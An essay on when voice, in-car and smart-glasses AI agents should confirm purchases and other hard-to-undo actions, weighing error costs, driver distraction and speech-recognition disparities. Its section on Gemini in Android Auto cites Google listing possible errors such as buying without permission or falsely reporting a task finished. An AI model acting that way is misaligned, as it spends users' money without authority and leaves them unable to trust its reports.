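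The rule needs care because "cancel" can mean two things. Wang and colleagues separate "Cancel the web page you were writing", which stops the assistant's own work, from "Cancel my order", which asks it to do something new at a shop. Cancelling the task before the agent has paid for the Denver ticket loses almost nothing, but cancelling a non-refundable ticket after it has paid may lose the user $200. The agent should therefore treat a request to cancel a ticket it has already bought as a new irreversible action and ask before carrying it out.

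Stopping can also cause problems. If an agent stops after booking the outbound flight but before booking the return, the user is left with half a trip. The agent should still stop when told, then immediately say what it has and hasn't bought. *Jarvis* also distinguishes stopping speech from stopping the task. A user who says "stop talking" halfway through a summary may still want the ticket, but hasn't approved buying it.

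### Speakers whom the software mishears

When an assistant checks a request aloud, it relies on speech recognition twice, once for the request and once for the user's answer. Software that recognises some people's speech poorly therefore makes more mistakes with their orders and is worse at understanding their corrections.

In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from five companies on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States, and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now several years old, but accents still affected voice agents in 2026. When Ray and colleagues switched from American to more varied accents on retail tasks, xAI's success rate fell from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, while Google's hardly changed, going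 from 45% to 44%. They used synthetic voices, so results may differ for real speakers.

An average error rate also doesn't show which words the software gets wrong. Xu and colleagues note that one wrong name or number can change an action even if the rest of the transcript is perfect. For the traveller, it matters if the software mishears "Newark" but not if it mishears "please".

People with speech impairments have a further problem with timing. Many systems treat silence as the end of a turn, which can cut off slow speakers. A person who stammers may pause for several seconds between "Book the flight on" and "Wednesday", and if the agent starts talking during the pause, it may also miss the day. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the six systems completed only 33% to 56% of tasks in which the speaker paused mid-sentence, and those were ordinary pauses.

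Suppose two travellers are equally good at noticing errors in a spoken summary, and each catches 40%. The agent understands 95% of the first traveller's corrections and 75% of the second's, so the question exposes 38% of errors for one and 30% for the other. Suppose also that the agent gets the second traveller's ticket wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%. With the earlier prices, the choice for the Denver ticket looks like this:

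| | First traveller | Second traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without asking | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Total loss with a spoken question | $4.10 | $8.00 |
| Total loss from waiting for a screen | $6.00 | $6.50 |

The agent should ask the first traveller but wait until the second has a screen, although both would listen equally well. The second traveller gets slower service because of the speech software.

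Better recognition would remove the difference, and so would a way to answer without speaking. If a traveller presses one for Tuesday or two for Wednesday on a phone keypad, the agent can't mishear the choice. Key presses make errors in the date less likely and corrections more reliable. If they bring the second traveller's chance of a wrong ticket back to 5%, and the agent accepts corrections by key press too, the total loss from asking falls to $4 and the traveller no longer has to wait.

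## Ordering dinner through Gemini while driving

A driver usually has a screen as well as a loudspeaker, but can look at it only briefly. In May 2026, Google announced that drivers would be able to order dinner through Android Auto, which shows a phone's apps on the car's screen. Kim (2026), in *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*, describes a driver who asks Gemini to double their usual order of fish tacos for pickup. Gemini prepares the order through DoorDash, a food-ordering company, and the driver confirms it with a tap. The restaurant then cooks the food while the driver is on the way.

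Google said the feature would arrive later in 2026 on phones with Gemini Intelligence, its set of features that carry out tasks across apps. It does not appear to have launched by the start of December. *Android Auto’s next Gemini upgrade is leaving non-Pixel phones behind* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that Gemini Intelligence would reach Android Auto "soon", at first only with Google's Pixel phones. In Google's example, a friend texts to ask where a pilates class is, Gemini finds the address in a confirmation email, and the driver sends it with one tap. The December update lets drivers summarise long emails, star messages and reschedule calendar events by voice, according to *Gemini on Android Auto can now summarize long emails* (Keverenge, 2026). Neither article mentions food orders.

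Kim does not describe the confirmation screen, so the driver might see every item or only a total and a button. Kim also does not say whether anything changes when the car is parked. Android Auto will play videos only in a parked car, and some apps will switch to audio only when the driver sets off. How much of an order is shown could also depend on whether the car is parked.

Google already offers a version of the ordering feature on phones, where the user can watch Gemini work, take over and place the final order. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists mistakes Gemini might make, such as adding the wrong quantity, forgetting an item, buying something without permission or reporting that it has finished when it hasn't. Google says monitoring the task is the most important protection and makes users responsible for mistaken purchases. Gemini could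 get the quantity wrong when doubling the taco order, and a driver can't safely watch for that mistake.

The driver also can't choose when the confirmation appears. In TechYes' hands-on test of the phone version, *Gemini task automation uber doordash hands on*, Gemini took about nine minutes to put together a teriyaki order. A car at 30 miles an hour covers four and a half miles in that time, so a driver who asked for dinner on a quiet road might have to confirm it at a busy junction. Gemini may also interrupt earlier, because it asks the user what to do if an item is out of stock (Perishable News, *Google Gemini and DoorDash Partner to Order Food*, 2026).

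Apple is stricter about what a chatbot may display in a car. In 2026, it opened CarPlay, the iPhone's counterpart to Android Auto, to other companies' chatbots, but required them to work mainly by voice and not answer with text or pictures. A driver who ordered dinner through one of them would have to listen to the details of the order.

Assistants built into cars can also control the car itself. Engadget's *Android Auto's big 2026 makeover is Gemini at its most practical* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Google employee in a stationary Volvo EX60 had Gemini turn the sunroof opaque. This command needs no confirmation, because the driver notices the result at once and can reverse it with another command. The driver may not notice a mistake in the taco order until they open the bag.

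### How much a driver can read

In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published voluntary guidelines for screens built into cars. They limit each look away from the road to two seconds and the total for a task to 12 seconds. An earlier industry guideline allowed a total of 20 seconds.

NHTSA planned two more sets of guidelines, one for phones and other portable devices and one for voice systems. It has never published the voice guidelines, as Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*. Researchers therefore judge voice assistants by the limits for screens.

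At four words a second, roughly the average speed of silent reading, a driver can read eight words in a two-second glance and 48 words in 12 seconds. A complete summary of the taco order might look like this:

"The order is for pickup at 6:40 from Rosa's Taqueria, 418 Main Street. It includes six fish tacos on corn tortillas, with no onion and extra salsa, and two orders of rice and beans. The subtotal is $37, and a $3 tax and $3 service fee bring the total to $43. The payment card is the Visa ending in 4421."

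That is 33 words and numbers, which take just over eight seconds to read. The driver would need at least five glances and would have less than four seconds left to find their place each time and press the button. An order for a family of four, with instructions for each dish, could easily exceed 48 words.

Real glances are also much shorter than two seconds. In the road tests by Monk and colleagues, drivers having a brief exchange with Gemini looked at the screen for an average of 0.7 seconds at a time. At about three words per glance, the taco order would take 12 glances. Longer glances would reduce that number but might be more dangerous. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of everyday driving in 100 vehicles, which found that looking away for 1.7 seconds or more significantly increased the risk of an accident, so even a glance within the two-second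 limit could be risky.

A designer could shorten the summary to "6 fish tacos, Main Street, 6:40, $43", seven words that fit into one glance. The driver could then catch a wrong quantity or the wrong branch, which matters to someone driving there. But it leaves out the rice and beans, and "double the order" could mean doubling those too. For a repeat order, it may be better to show only the changes, such as "Doubled: tacos, rice. Total $43." This relies on the app having the right record of the usual order.

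The summary, like a spoken read-back, should be based on the order in the cart, not on what the driver asked for. A picture in Google's *Gemini is here for Android Auto* shows the driver's spoken request written out beside a list of restaurants. A driver reading that text would not be able to tell if the cart had the wrong quantity.

### Testing Gemini on the road

Eye-tracking glasses can record how long a driver looks away from the road, but not whether a driver who is looking at it is paying attention. To measure attention, researchers use the detection response task. In the version that Monk and colleagues used, a device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a switch on one finger when they felt it. A press counted if it came between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the vibration began. Drivers whose minds are busy miss more of the vibrations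 and respond more slowly to the ones they notice.

Monk and colleagues tested Gemini Live, a mode for spoken conversation, on public roads in Maryland. They recruited 32 drivers to reach a target of 24 and excluded six, for reasons that included equipment failures and driving ability. Three of the five researchers work at Exponent, a consulting firm, and two work at Google, so the study is partly Google's assessment of its own product.

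Each driver did five tasks: following a map without spoken directions, making a hands-free phone call, having a single exchange with Gemini, having a longer conversation with it, and taking a difficult memory test. In the memory test, drivers judged whether sums were correct while remembering a list of words. The map stayed on the screen during all five tasks.

| Task | Approximate length | Vibrations missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
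|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the map | 5 minutes | 28.7% | 0.58 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
| Hands-free call | 1.5 minutes | 43.1% | 0.60 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| One exchange with Gemini | 35 seconds | 44.5% | 0.70 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
| Longer conversation with Gemini | 2 minutes | 43.0% | 0.63 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Memory test | 5 to 6 minutes | 52.3% | 0.48 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

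Talking to Gemini took up about as much attention as a phone call and more than following the map. The longer conversation was less demanding than the memory test. Drivers did not become less attentive as a conversation went on. They took 0.99 seconds on average to respond to the vibrations they noticed during the longer conversation, compared with 0.89 seconds with only the map. At 45 miles an hour, the highest speed limit on the route, a car travels about two metres in that extra tenth of a second.

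The comparison with phone calls is imprecise. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that the detection response task is good at separating very easy tasks from very hard ones but poor at separating those in between. Gemini could therefore be somewhat more or less distracting than a call without the test detecting the difference. Participants were also divided, with eleven disagreeing that talking to Gemini took the same mental effort as a call. Six of those eleven said it took more.

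The time spent looking at the screen is also hard to interpret. The single exchange, the task most like a quick dinner order, easily met the 12-second limit, partly because it lasted only 35 seconds. Drivers looked at the screen for about 16% of that time, compared with less than 6% when only following the map. Between glances, they watched the road for an average of 3.9 seconds. Monk and colleagues cite research suggesting that six seconds is enough to regain awareness of the traffic, and the single exchange was the only task with an average below that.

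In the longer conversation, drivers watched the road for 7.4 seconds between glances, but too many of them looked at the screen for more than 12 seconds in total. It therefore failed NHTSA's test, though it met the industry's 20-second limit.

The study conditions were fairly easy. The route avoided highways, the researchers chose quiet times of day, and the participants already used voice assistants at least three times a week. Drivers could talk about whatever they liked and did not have to get anything right. To check whether a cart contains six tacos or three, drivers would probably have to concentrate more and look at the screen more than they would to ask for a trivia question.

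### Attention after the conversation ends

In studies from the 2010s, University of Utah researchers working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that drivers' attention could remain impaired for up to 27 seconds after they finished a voice task such as making a call or changing the music. A car at 45 miles an hour travels a third of a mile in that time.

Those voice systems were much worse than today's. They often misheard drivers and led them through rigid menus, so part of the effect may have come from drivers trying to work out what the system had done. But the figures from Monk and colleagues cover drivers' attention during each task, not afterwards, so they don't show that the effect has gone away.

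If it hasn't, several short questions distract the driver for longer than one extended exchange. Suppose an agent asks three ten-second questions a few minutes apart, about an out-of-stock item, the pickup time and the payment. If the driver's attention stays reduced for 27 seconds after each question, the distraction lasts 111 seconds in total. Asking all three together cuts this to 57 seconds, so the agent should collect its questions and ask them at once.

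A red light is also a worse time to ask than it seems, because if the light turns green just as the driver answers, the 27 seconds begin as they enter the junction.

Bond and colleagues got a more favourable result in a driving simulator. Forty drivers, with an average age of 24, each drove three 15-minute routes: one without an assistant, one with an assistant that only played scripted remarks, and one with an assistant based on ChatGPT that they could also talk to. Each route had four hazards, such as a car cutting in or a child running into the road. With the ChatGPT assistant, the drivers accelerated and braked more evenly and kept a steadier position in the lane.

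This doesn't show that ordering food makes people drive better. Drivers didn't have to give the assistant a task or even talk to it. After each hazard, a researcher played a sympathetic remark through it, so part of what drivers heard was scripted in this condition too. Having someone to talk to may well help on a dull road. Bond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a spoken task late in a long drive improved tired drivers' lane-keeping. But unlike someone talking for company, a driver ordering dinner can't choose when to talk, because they have to answer when the order is ready.

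None of these studies measured whether drivers notice a wrong order. Participants in the Gemini study gave a median score of five out of five to the statement that Gemini "successfully accomplished what I asked it to do", but that was only their impression. Researchers could test this fairly easily by having people order food on a closed track or in a simulator, with a mistake in one of every five orders. Counting the mistakes that drivers catch would replace the 40% assumed for spoken checks with a measured figure, and counting the vibrations they miss would show how much attention each check takes.

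### What a confirmation costs on the road

Asking a driver to confirm the order protects $43 worth of food, but the distraction could cause a fatal crash. When the agent decides whether to interrupt, it should therefore treat asking as an action that can cause irreversible harm.

The likely harm depends on how the driver has to confirm. Monk and colleagues summarise many experiments in which conversation slows drivers' reactions, yet studies of everyday driving find no increase in crashes among people talking on hands-free phones or to passengers. Such studies do find more crashes and near-crashes when drivers look at a device and operate it by hand. On this evidence, asking a spoken question is safer than making the driver find and press a button on a screen, which is how Google plans to confirm dinner orders.

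Drivers probably avoid crashes during conversations by slowing down, leaving more space or pausing the conversation when traffic gets difficult. An agent can take this protection away if it sets a time limit for the answer or keeps repeating the question. It should keep the order ready and let the driver ignore the question for as long as they need to.

Confirmations can also go badly wrong when the software keeps mishearing the user. A reviewer for Android Authority described dictating a message to Gemini while driving. Gemini read the message back, and trying to correct wrong names, capital letters and punctuation written out as words took up several minutes of the reviewer's attention. The reviewer then gave up and sent the message with errors still in it. This is one person's experience, but the same thing could happen to anyone whose voice the software understands poorly.

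The earlier calculation can include the risk of a crash in c, the cost of asking. Suppose crashes cost an average of $0.40 per mile driven, including a value for injuries and deaths. At 30 miles an hour, that is $0.20 a minute. If a spoken question and its after-effects last a minute and double the risk of a crash, they add $0.20 to the $1 already assumed for the driver's time and attention. The expected loss at which asking becomes worthwhile then rises from $2.50 to $3. If the driver has to read a screen instead, and this makes a crash five times as likely for that minute, the added cost is $0.80 and the threshold rises to $4.50, unless the driver catches more errors by reading than by listening.

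If a wrong dinner order costs $40 and the driver can't undo it, asking aloud is worthwhile only if more than 7.5% of orders would otherwise be wrong. With a 5% chance of error, the expected loss is $2, so the agent should not ask. At most, it should announce the order and pause for objections. Asking aloud is still barely worthwhile for the $200 Denver ticket, because it costs $4.20 in total, compared with an expected loss of $5 without asking.

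With these figures, road safety rules out many questions that would protect only a little money, but not those that would protect a lot. Kim says more than 250 million cars on the road can use Android Auto. If ten million drivers each answered one unnecessary question a day, the extra crashes would cost $2 million a day. Most drivers would be unaffected, but a few people would be severely injured, including pedestrians who had nothing to do with the orders.

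The conclusion depends heavily on the invented numbers. If hands-free conversation adds no crashes, as the studies of everyday driving suggest, a spoken question adds almost no risk. However, those studies covered ordinary conversations, which people can pause freely, and it is unclear whether the finding applies to checking an order.

A spoken "yes" also has the same weakness in a car as it had with Alexa's dollhouses. Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car* warns that Gemini in Android Auto responds to anyone in the car, including children. The driver could press a button on the steering wheel without looking, and a child in the back seat can't easily reach it. Some cars already have a button there for starting Gemini, so a designer could use it to approve an order that the agent has just read out.

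### Waiting until the car is parked

An agent that waits until the car is parked avoids distracting the driver. This works well for a $2,000 bank transfer, which can usually wait half an hour, but for other requests the delay can do more harm than a mistake would.

| Request | Harm from waiting until parked | Harm from a mistake | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 bank transfer | Usually small | Up to $2,000 | Hold it |
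| Dinner for pickup | A wait at the restaurant | The price of the food | Hold it briefly, then announce it and order |
| Message about being late | The message arrives too late to help | Usually a second message | Check the recipient and the time, then send it |
| Moving an appointment that is an hour away | The driver follows the old plan | The driver misses the appointment | Ask about the new time |
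| Emergency call | Possibly a death | A short interruption for the operator | Call at once |

Suppose the restaurant is 25 minutes away and needs 20 minutes to cook the food. The agent can hold the order for five minutes without making the driver wait at the restaurant. If the driver stops for petrol in that time, they can check the full summary on the screen, and the total loss falls from $2 to $0.70, made up of $0.50 for the driver's attention and $0.20 for the mistakes they miss. But if the agent holds the order until the driver arrives, the driver has to wait 20 minutes for the food. At $20 an hour, that costs $6.67, much more than the expected loss from ordering without a check.

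An unfinished order does little harm in itself. Google says that if the user never completes an order on the phone, the items may stay in the cart. So the agent can prepare the order as soon as the driver asks, wait for a stop, and decide near the end of the five minutes whether to go ahead. It should tell the driver which of these it is doing, so that the driver doesn't think dinner is being cooked when the items are still in the cart.

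A message about being late is useless if the agent holds it until the driver arrives. Its main details are the recipient and the arrival time. The agent can take the time from the navigation system, and Google says Gemini can already add it to a message. The agent can then read out one short sentence, such as "Telling Priya you'll be there at ten past seven", and ignore any doubts about punctuation. If the time turns out to be wrong, it can send another message.

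Some messages mix urgent and sensitive information. A driver might dictate, "Tell my manager I'll be late because the scan took longer than expected." The manager needs to know about the delay now, but if the message goes to the whole team, the driver can't take back the mention of a medical scan. The agent could send "I'll be about 20 minutes late" and hold back the explanation until the driver can check the recipient on a screen. It would have to tell the driver that it had left something out.

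The new calendar feature shows how quickly a reversible action can have lasting effects. In Keverenge's example, someone emails to say that an appointment is an hour later, and the driver asks Gemini to move it. If Gemini has misread the email and the driver goes home for an hour, they will miss the appointment, even though they can still move the calendar entry back. Holding the change until the car is parked doesn't help, because the driver has to decide where to go while still driving. The agent should read out the old and new times, preferably with the sentence from the email that gives the new one.

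The agent should place an emergency call without asking for confirmation, because any delay could do far more harm than a mistaken call. If the agent has misheard, the driver will hear an operator answer and can explain. The agent should also use an ordinary phone call, which has fewer steps that can fail than having an agent interpret a request and work through an app. Google tells people not to use its phone feature for operating apps when they have an emergency, and not to rely on Gemini in the car for safety-related matters.

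Sometimes an action is too urgent to hold until the end of the trip and too risky to approve by voice. A bank might give a customer ten minutes to approve a large payment. The agent can suggest pulling over somewhere safe. If the driver values the time and inconvenience of a five-minute stop at $5, the calculation is the same as for holding the transfer, which was well worth it when $2,000 was at stake. If the driver is happy for a passenger to see the account, the passenger can read the details on the phone so the driver doesn't have to stop.

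Drivers can also check an order before they set off, which is often the best time. Someone who regularly picks up dinner could save the usual order at home, after checking the branch, dishes and instructions on a full screen. On the road, the agent would then have to confirm only that night's change with the driver. The driver could also approve a spending limit in advance, such as $50 at that restaurant. The agent could then order the tacos without asking, but would have to stop if doubling the order brought the total to $60.

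## Smart glasses that act for the wearer

A driver eventually parks and can look at a full screen. Someone wearing smart glasses may give an agent errands all day, while cooking, walking or carrying shopping, and how much they can check depends first on the glasses. A survey of these devices by Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, covers several types:

| Type of glasses | Example | What the wearer could check about the Denver ticket |
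|---|---|---|
| Camera and speakers, no display | Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2 | Whatever the agent says aloud |
| Small text display, no camera | Even Realities G1 | A few lines, such as the date and price |
| Camera and display | Meta Ray-Ban Display | A few lines, which the wearer can answer using a wristband |
| Fuller overlay | RayNeo X3 Pro | More text, or images that stay fixed in the room |

A larger overlay could show the whole booking page, but it would cover more of the street. Zhang and colleagues say that visual information is worthwhile only if it justifies the attention it takes, particularly when the wearer is moving.

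### From "add this to my cart" to a full cart

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs from Ray-Ban Meta glasses and reports back only by voice. The wearer might hold up a product and say "Add this to my Amazon cart." The glasses send the sound and about one picture a second through a phone to Google's Gemini Live. Gemini can't open websites in this setup, so it passes a written description of the task to OpenClaw, an open-source agent on the wearer's own computer or a rented server. OpenClaw searches Amazon, adds the product to the cart and sends back the result, which Gemini reads out.

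According to a guide on the *VisionClaw* GitHub page, Gemini first says something like "Sure, adding that now", then hands over the task, and speaks again when the task is finished. The guide lists no step in which Gemini asks for approval. Mohanadasan, who uses the software, notes in *I Put OpenClaw Inside My Ray Ban Meta Glasses* that the wearer can cancel a running task, and advises people to set up strict approval gates in OpenClaw themselves. In everyday use, the median time from request to response was 12 seconds, so the wearer has a few seconds to object, but no guaranteed pause before the agent commits to an action.

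"Adding that now" also gives the wearer nothing to check. If Gemini said "Adding the decaf, 500 grams", the wearer could compare that with the packet in their hand. Naming the product matters more for glasses than for a smart speaker, because "this" refers to something in a picture. A second model that reviewed only the words of the request couldn't tell whether the agent had picked the right product. The picture may also be out of date. One wearer asked about a printed paper without realising it had moved out of view, and the system correctly used an earlier image. When shopping, a system that uses earlier images could add a product to the cart after the wearer has returned it to the shelf.

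The researchers had 12 people do four tasks: copy a receipt into a note, draft an email to the author of a printed paper, look up a book and add it to a cart if its rating was high enough, and control a lamp. Each person used VisionClaw and two alternatives, a phone version of the agent that couldn't see and glasses that could see but not act. Tasks took 13% less time on average with VisionClaw than with the phone agent, and 37% less than with the glasses that couldn't act. The difference between VisionClaw and the phone agent was not statistically significant on any task.

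VisionClaw failed 7 of its 48 tasks, the phone agent failed 5, and people who used the glasses only for information and did the rest themselves failed 1. These differences could be due to chance, but five of VisionClaw's seven failures were on receipts, where it misread small print. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference in reliability. They rated their confidence that the system had completed the task correctly at 5.1 out of 7, both with VisionClaw and when they did the rest themselves.

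Four of the researchers then used VisionClaw in their daily lives in February and March 2026 and made 555 spoken requests. About a fifth involved shopping and a seventh messages. They were happy to hand over low-stakes tasks, and found waiting less stressful than staring at a phone. But they still used a screen to check purchases and emails to important contacts. They knew the system's faults better than an ordinary user would, which may have made them more careful.

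They also couldn't always tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed. A wearer who hears nothing may repeat the request. Repeating a weather lookup does little harm, but repeating a ticket purchase could buy a second ticket. The agent did once point out a duplicate in a shopping cart. An agent could check whether the first purchase went through before repeating it.

### Paying by voice at the counter

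VisionClaw's wearers mostly stopped after adding items to the cart, but some glasses can also make payments. GlassPay is a service from Alipay+, Ant International's network connecting digital wallets with shops. Alipay+ announced the first payment from smart glasses on 19 June 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Alipay Touts World’s First Smart Glasses Embedded Payment Transaction*.

The wearer sets up GlassPay on a phone. They verify their identity, put on the glasses and read a text aloud so the system can record a voiceprint, a pattern that distinguishes their voice from other people's. They also set a daily spending limit.

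To pay, the wearer says something like "Hi Glass, pay 5 dollars" and looks at the shop's QR code. If the code contains the amount, the glasses display it; otherwise, the wearer says it. The wearer can correct a wrong amount by saying another one, and says "confirm" to approve the payment. The system then checks the voice against the voiceprint, makes the payment and shows the result. nxtmag's *Ant International World’s First Iris-Authenticated AR Smart Glasses Payment System* reports that Alipay+ has since added iris recognition, which it tested on its Hong Kong wallet.

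The voiceprint check should prevent orders like Alexa's dollhouses, since neither a television nor a child should pass it. It doesn't help if the wearer approves the wrong amount. GlassPay also works on glasses without a display. AAP's *Rokid and Ant International Announce Integration of Smart Glasses Payment Capability* lists one such model, the Rokid Ai Glasses Style, among those that received it in 2026. Alipay+'s documentation illustrates a payment only on glasses with a display, and doesn't explain how glasses without one present an amount that comes from the code. If they don't read the amount aloud, the wearer says "confirm" without having heard it.

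The documentation doesn't mention showing the shop's name either. If a thief pasted their own payment code over the shop's, the wearer could approve the right amount for the wrong recipient. At a counter, though, the cashier also expects the money and will probably notice that it hasn't arrived. Nobody provides that second check when an agent buys something online. The daily limit helps in both cases, because a wearer who sets it at $50 can't lose more than that in a day.

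A payment at a counter is also a much narrower task than buying a ticket. The wearer has already picked the coffee and is standing in front of the seller, so only the amount and the recipient can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues explain why success at one such task is weak evidence about another. They hold that a claim about what glasses can do applies to a particular combination of task, hardware, feedback to the wearer, authority to act and level of risk, and needs new evidence if any of these changes. By this standard, VisionClaw's success in filling carts doesn't show that it can be trusted to pay, and an agent's results on a full screen don't carry over to glasses that give only spoken feedback.

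The survey argues that authority should be treated separately because a person can repeat a question after a wrong answer, whereas an unauthorised purchase can affect the wearer and other people long afterwards. It also argues that the same function needs different thresholds in daily life, industry and healthcare. It says the Meta Ray-Ban Display's camera, display and wristband make it easier to confirm and correct an action, but public evidence doesn't yet show that the device is mature enough to be used for taking actions.

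### Estimating whether the wearer is free

The same camera that identifies a product can show what the wearer is doing, so an agent could ask for approval when the wearer seems free and wait when they seem busy. The 2024 system Human I/O is a detailed attempt at this kind of sensing. It rates how available a person's eyes, ears, voice and hands are.

Human I/O takes a new reading every second. One model captions the camera image, and a language model uses the caption to describe what the person is doing and where they are. Other software measures noise and brightness and looks for hands and the objects they hold. GPT-4 receives all of this as text, reasons through it and rates each channel from "available" to "unavailable". To keep the ratings from flickering, the system reports one only if most of the last five agree, and otherwise outputs "Unsure".

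Liu and colleagues, a different team from VisionClaw's, found that the system was 82% accurate overall. It rated the voice correctly 92% of the time, hearing 87%, the eyes 76% and the hands 73%. An agent that shows a price and needs a tap in reply therefore depends on the two least accurate ratings, those for the eyes and hands. Most errors were small, with 96% of ratings within one step of the right answer. Some errors came from misreading the activity. The system described both washing hands and stirring a pan as preparing food, and rated the hands "unavailable" for both, although someone stirring a pan can let go of the spoon.

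The full system took 20 seconds to produce a rating, long enough for a pedestrian to walk from a quiet pavement to the middle of a crossing. A faster version took two seconds, but its accuracy fell to 65% overall and 62% for the eyes. These tests used models from 2023, and current ones would probably be faster and more accurate.

Ten Google employees tried the faster version in a lab while they typed, washed their hands, dried their hair and ate crisps. The system let them answer a call by voice when their hands were wet, for example, and turned on captions when the hairdryer was running. All ten preferred having it, and they reported less effort and frustration. But none of the tasks involved approving something that would be hard to undo. If the system wrongly turned on captions, the user could just turn them off. People also disagreed about what counted as busy, and one was happy to tap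 a phone with wet hands.

*Sensible Agent* (Lee, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses similar information to change the form of a question. Its assistant suggests actions before the wearer asks, as a choice of several options, a yes-or-no question or just an icon. It uses icons only for low-stakes actions that the wearer almost certainly wants. It also selects speech or text for the suggestion, and which ways the wearer can answer: voice, nod, hand gesture or gaze. In a noisy place, for instance, it turns off voice replies.

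Ten people compared a headset prototype with an ordinary voice assistant in settings such as a museum, a kitchen and a bus. They took longer with the prototype, 28.5 seconds against 16.4, but rated the effort lower, at 20 out of 100 against 67. Part of the difference in effort arose because people had to think of a request themselves when using the voice assistant, so the study doesn't separately measure the benefit of adapting the question. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it included no high-stakes tasks.

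A reply that takes almost no effort can be a disadvantage for a payment. The prototype counted looking at an option for 3.5 seconds as choosing it, about the time it takes to read 14 words. Five participants said this conflicted with reading, and that they looked away to avoid selecting something by accident. A wearer could buy a ticket just by carefully reading a fare condition. People also nod without meaning to, for example while listening to a friend. Gazing and nodding suit a question about showing a museum label, but a bank transfer needs a deliberate reply, such as pressing a button on the frame after the details have appeared.

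### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose an agent in glasses with a small display is about to make the $2,000 bank transfer from the earlier examples, which has a 2% chance of being wrong. The display has room for the amount and the recipient. A wearer who is free catches 90% of errors at a cost of $0.50, as on any other screen. A wearer who is busy catches 40% at a cost of $1, like the driver who hears a spoken question. The agent can ask now or hold the transfer until later. The total losses are:

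| | Agent asks now | Agent holds the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer is free | $4.50 | $9.50 |
| Wearer is busy | $25.00 | $9.50 |

If the agent mistakes a free wearer for a busy one, the unnecessary delay costs $5. The opposite mistake causes an extra loss of $15.50. The agent should therefore ask only when it is at least 76% sure that the wearer is free. For the $20 lunch order, neither mistake costs more than $0.60, so it matters little whether the agent judges this correctly.

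How sure the agent should be that the wearer is free depends on how often the wearer is free, as well as on the estimate's 76% accuracy. If this wearer is free 60% of the time, an estimate of "free" is correct 83% of the time, and the agent should ask. If the wearer is free only 40% of the time, perhaps on a commute, an estimate of "free" is correct 68% of the time, and the agent should hold the transfer whatever the estimate.

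Even for the first wearer, the benefit is small. An agent that follows the estimates loses $8.71 per transfer on average, compared with $9.50 if it always holds the transfer and $6.50 if it always knows the truth. Sensing therefore provides only about a quarter of the possible gain. The 76% comes from Human I/O's ratings of the eyes on its four-step scale, and telling "free" from "busy" should be easier. But Human I/O would still miss a wearer who is lost in thought.

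The wearer usually knows whether they can look, so the agent could hold the transfer and say, "The transfer is ready. Say 'show me' when you can check it." This requires no sensing. If every free wearer answers at once, at an extra cost of $0.50, and every busy one waits, the average loss is $6.80. Some busy wearers will answer too soon, just as some sighted listeners overestimated how much fast speech they had followed. Still, with these figures, letting the wearer decide is better than relying on the estimates unless about 30% of busy wearers answer too soon.

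This also reduces the harm of wrongly labelling the wearer "busy". A wearer who is ready can say so and go ahead, instead of wondering why the agent refuses to act. The agent could still use the camera to challenge an obvious mistake, such as the wearer saying "show me" while cycling.

### Simpler signals, and the people in the picture

Some facts about the wearer's devices are easier to establish than whether their eyes are free:

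| Signal | What it tells the agent | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses have no display | The wearer can't read details on them | The wearer has a laptop open |
| Phone is connected to a car | The wearer is probably in a car | The wearer is a passenger |
| Phone is locked | Nobody is using the phone's apps | The phone is in the wearer's hand |
| Camera and microphone | What the wearer is doing, and how noisy it is | The wearer is distracted, or the activity is unclear |

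The first signal is the most useful because it never changes for a given pair of glasses. An agent that knows it can only speak can already apply the thresholds for speech. The other two device signals are good reasons to hold a large payment, but not to refuse a wearer who says they can look. Inactivity is an even weaker signal, as OpenAI's watch mode showed, and detecting a screen reader may be unfair to disabled users. Since people may not want a camera running all day, Liu and colleagues suggest inferring availability from a phone's motion sensors and patterns of use instead.

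A camera that checks every second whether the wearer is free also films their family, colleagues and strangers on the train, whereas the device signals don't record anyone else. Liu and colleagues tested Human I/O with users only in a lab because of concerns that included recording without consent, the security of data sent to remote servers, and possible bias against some groups.

Filming strangers is a more serious privacy concern when the glasses have an agent. The VisionClaw researchers were less worried about their own privacy than they had expected, but they point out that a stranger may also fear that the agent could identify them and look them up. A modest benefit on a few bank transfers is a poor reason to film strangers all day. If an agent uses the camera to judge whether the wearer is available, it could turn the camera on only when a high-stakes action is ready. With a system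 like Human I/O, this would delay the action by between a few seconds and half a minute, which matters little for a transfer.

### Handing the decision to a phone

People who wear smart glasses usually carry a phone, which has a much better screen. Participants in both VisionClaw studies wanted more feedback so that they could review or edit what the agent had done. The researchers suggest syncing the glasses with a phone, so that the wearer could start a task by voice and then see it on the phone. They consider this a short-term solution because it makes people depend on a screen again. That dependence may be acceptable for the few purchases worth checking.

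Taking out a phone costs some time. Alipay says a payment by phone takes 20 to 30 seconds, against a few seconds with glasses, as Finextra's *Alipay embeds payments into AR glasses* reports. If 30 seconds of attention costs $1, at the rate used for watch mode, and the check itself costs the usual $0.50, the total loss with a phone is:

1.50 + 0.1x

where x is again the expected loss from acting without asking. This is lower than the loss from acting silently when x is above about $1.67. For the Denver ticket, with an expected loss of $5, checking on the phone costs $2, compared with $4 for a spoken question. For the bank transfer, it costs $5.50, compared with $9.50 for waiting. So if the wearer can safely stop and take out a phone, the agent should order lunch without asking and send both the ticket and the transfer to the phone. At these prices, a spoken question is never the best choice.

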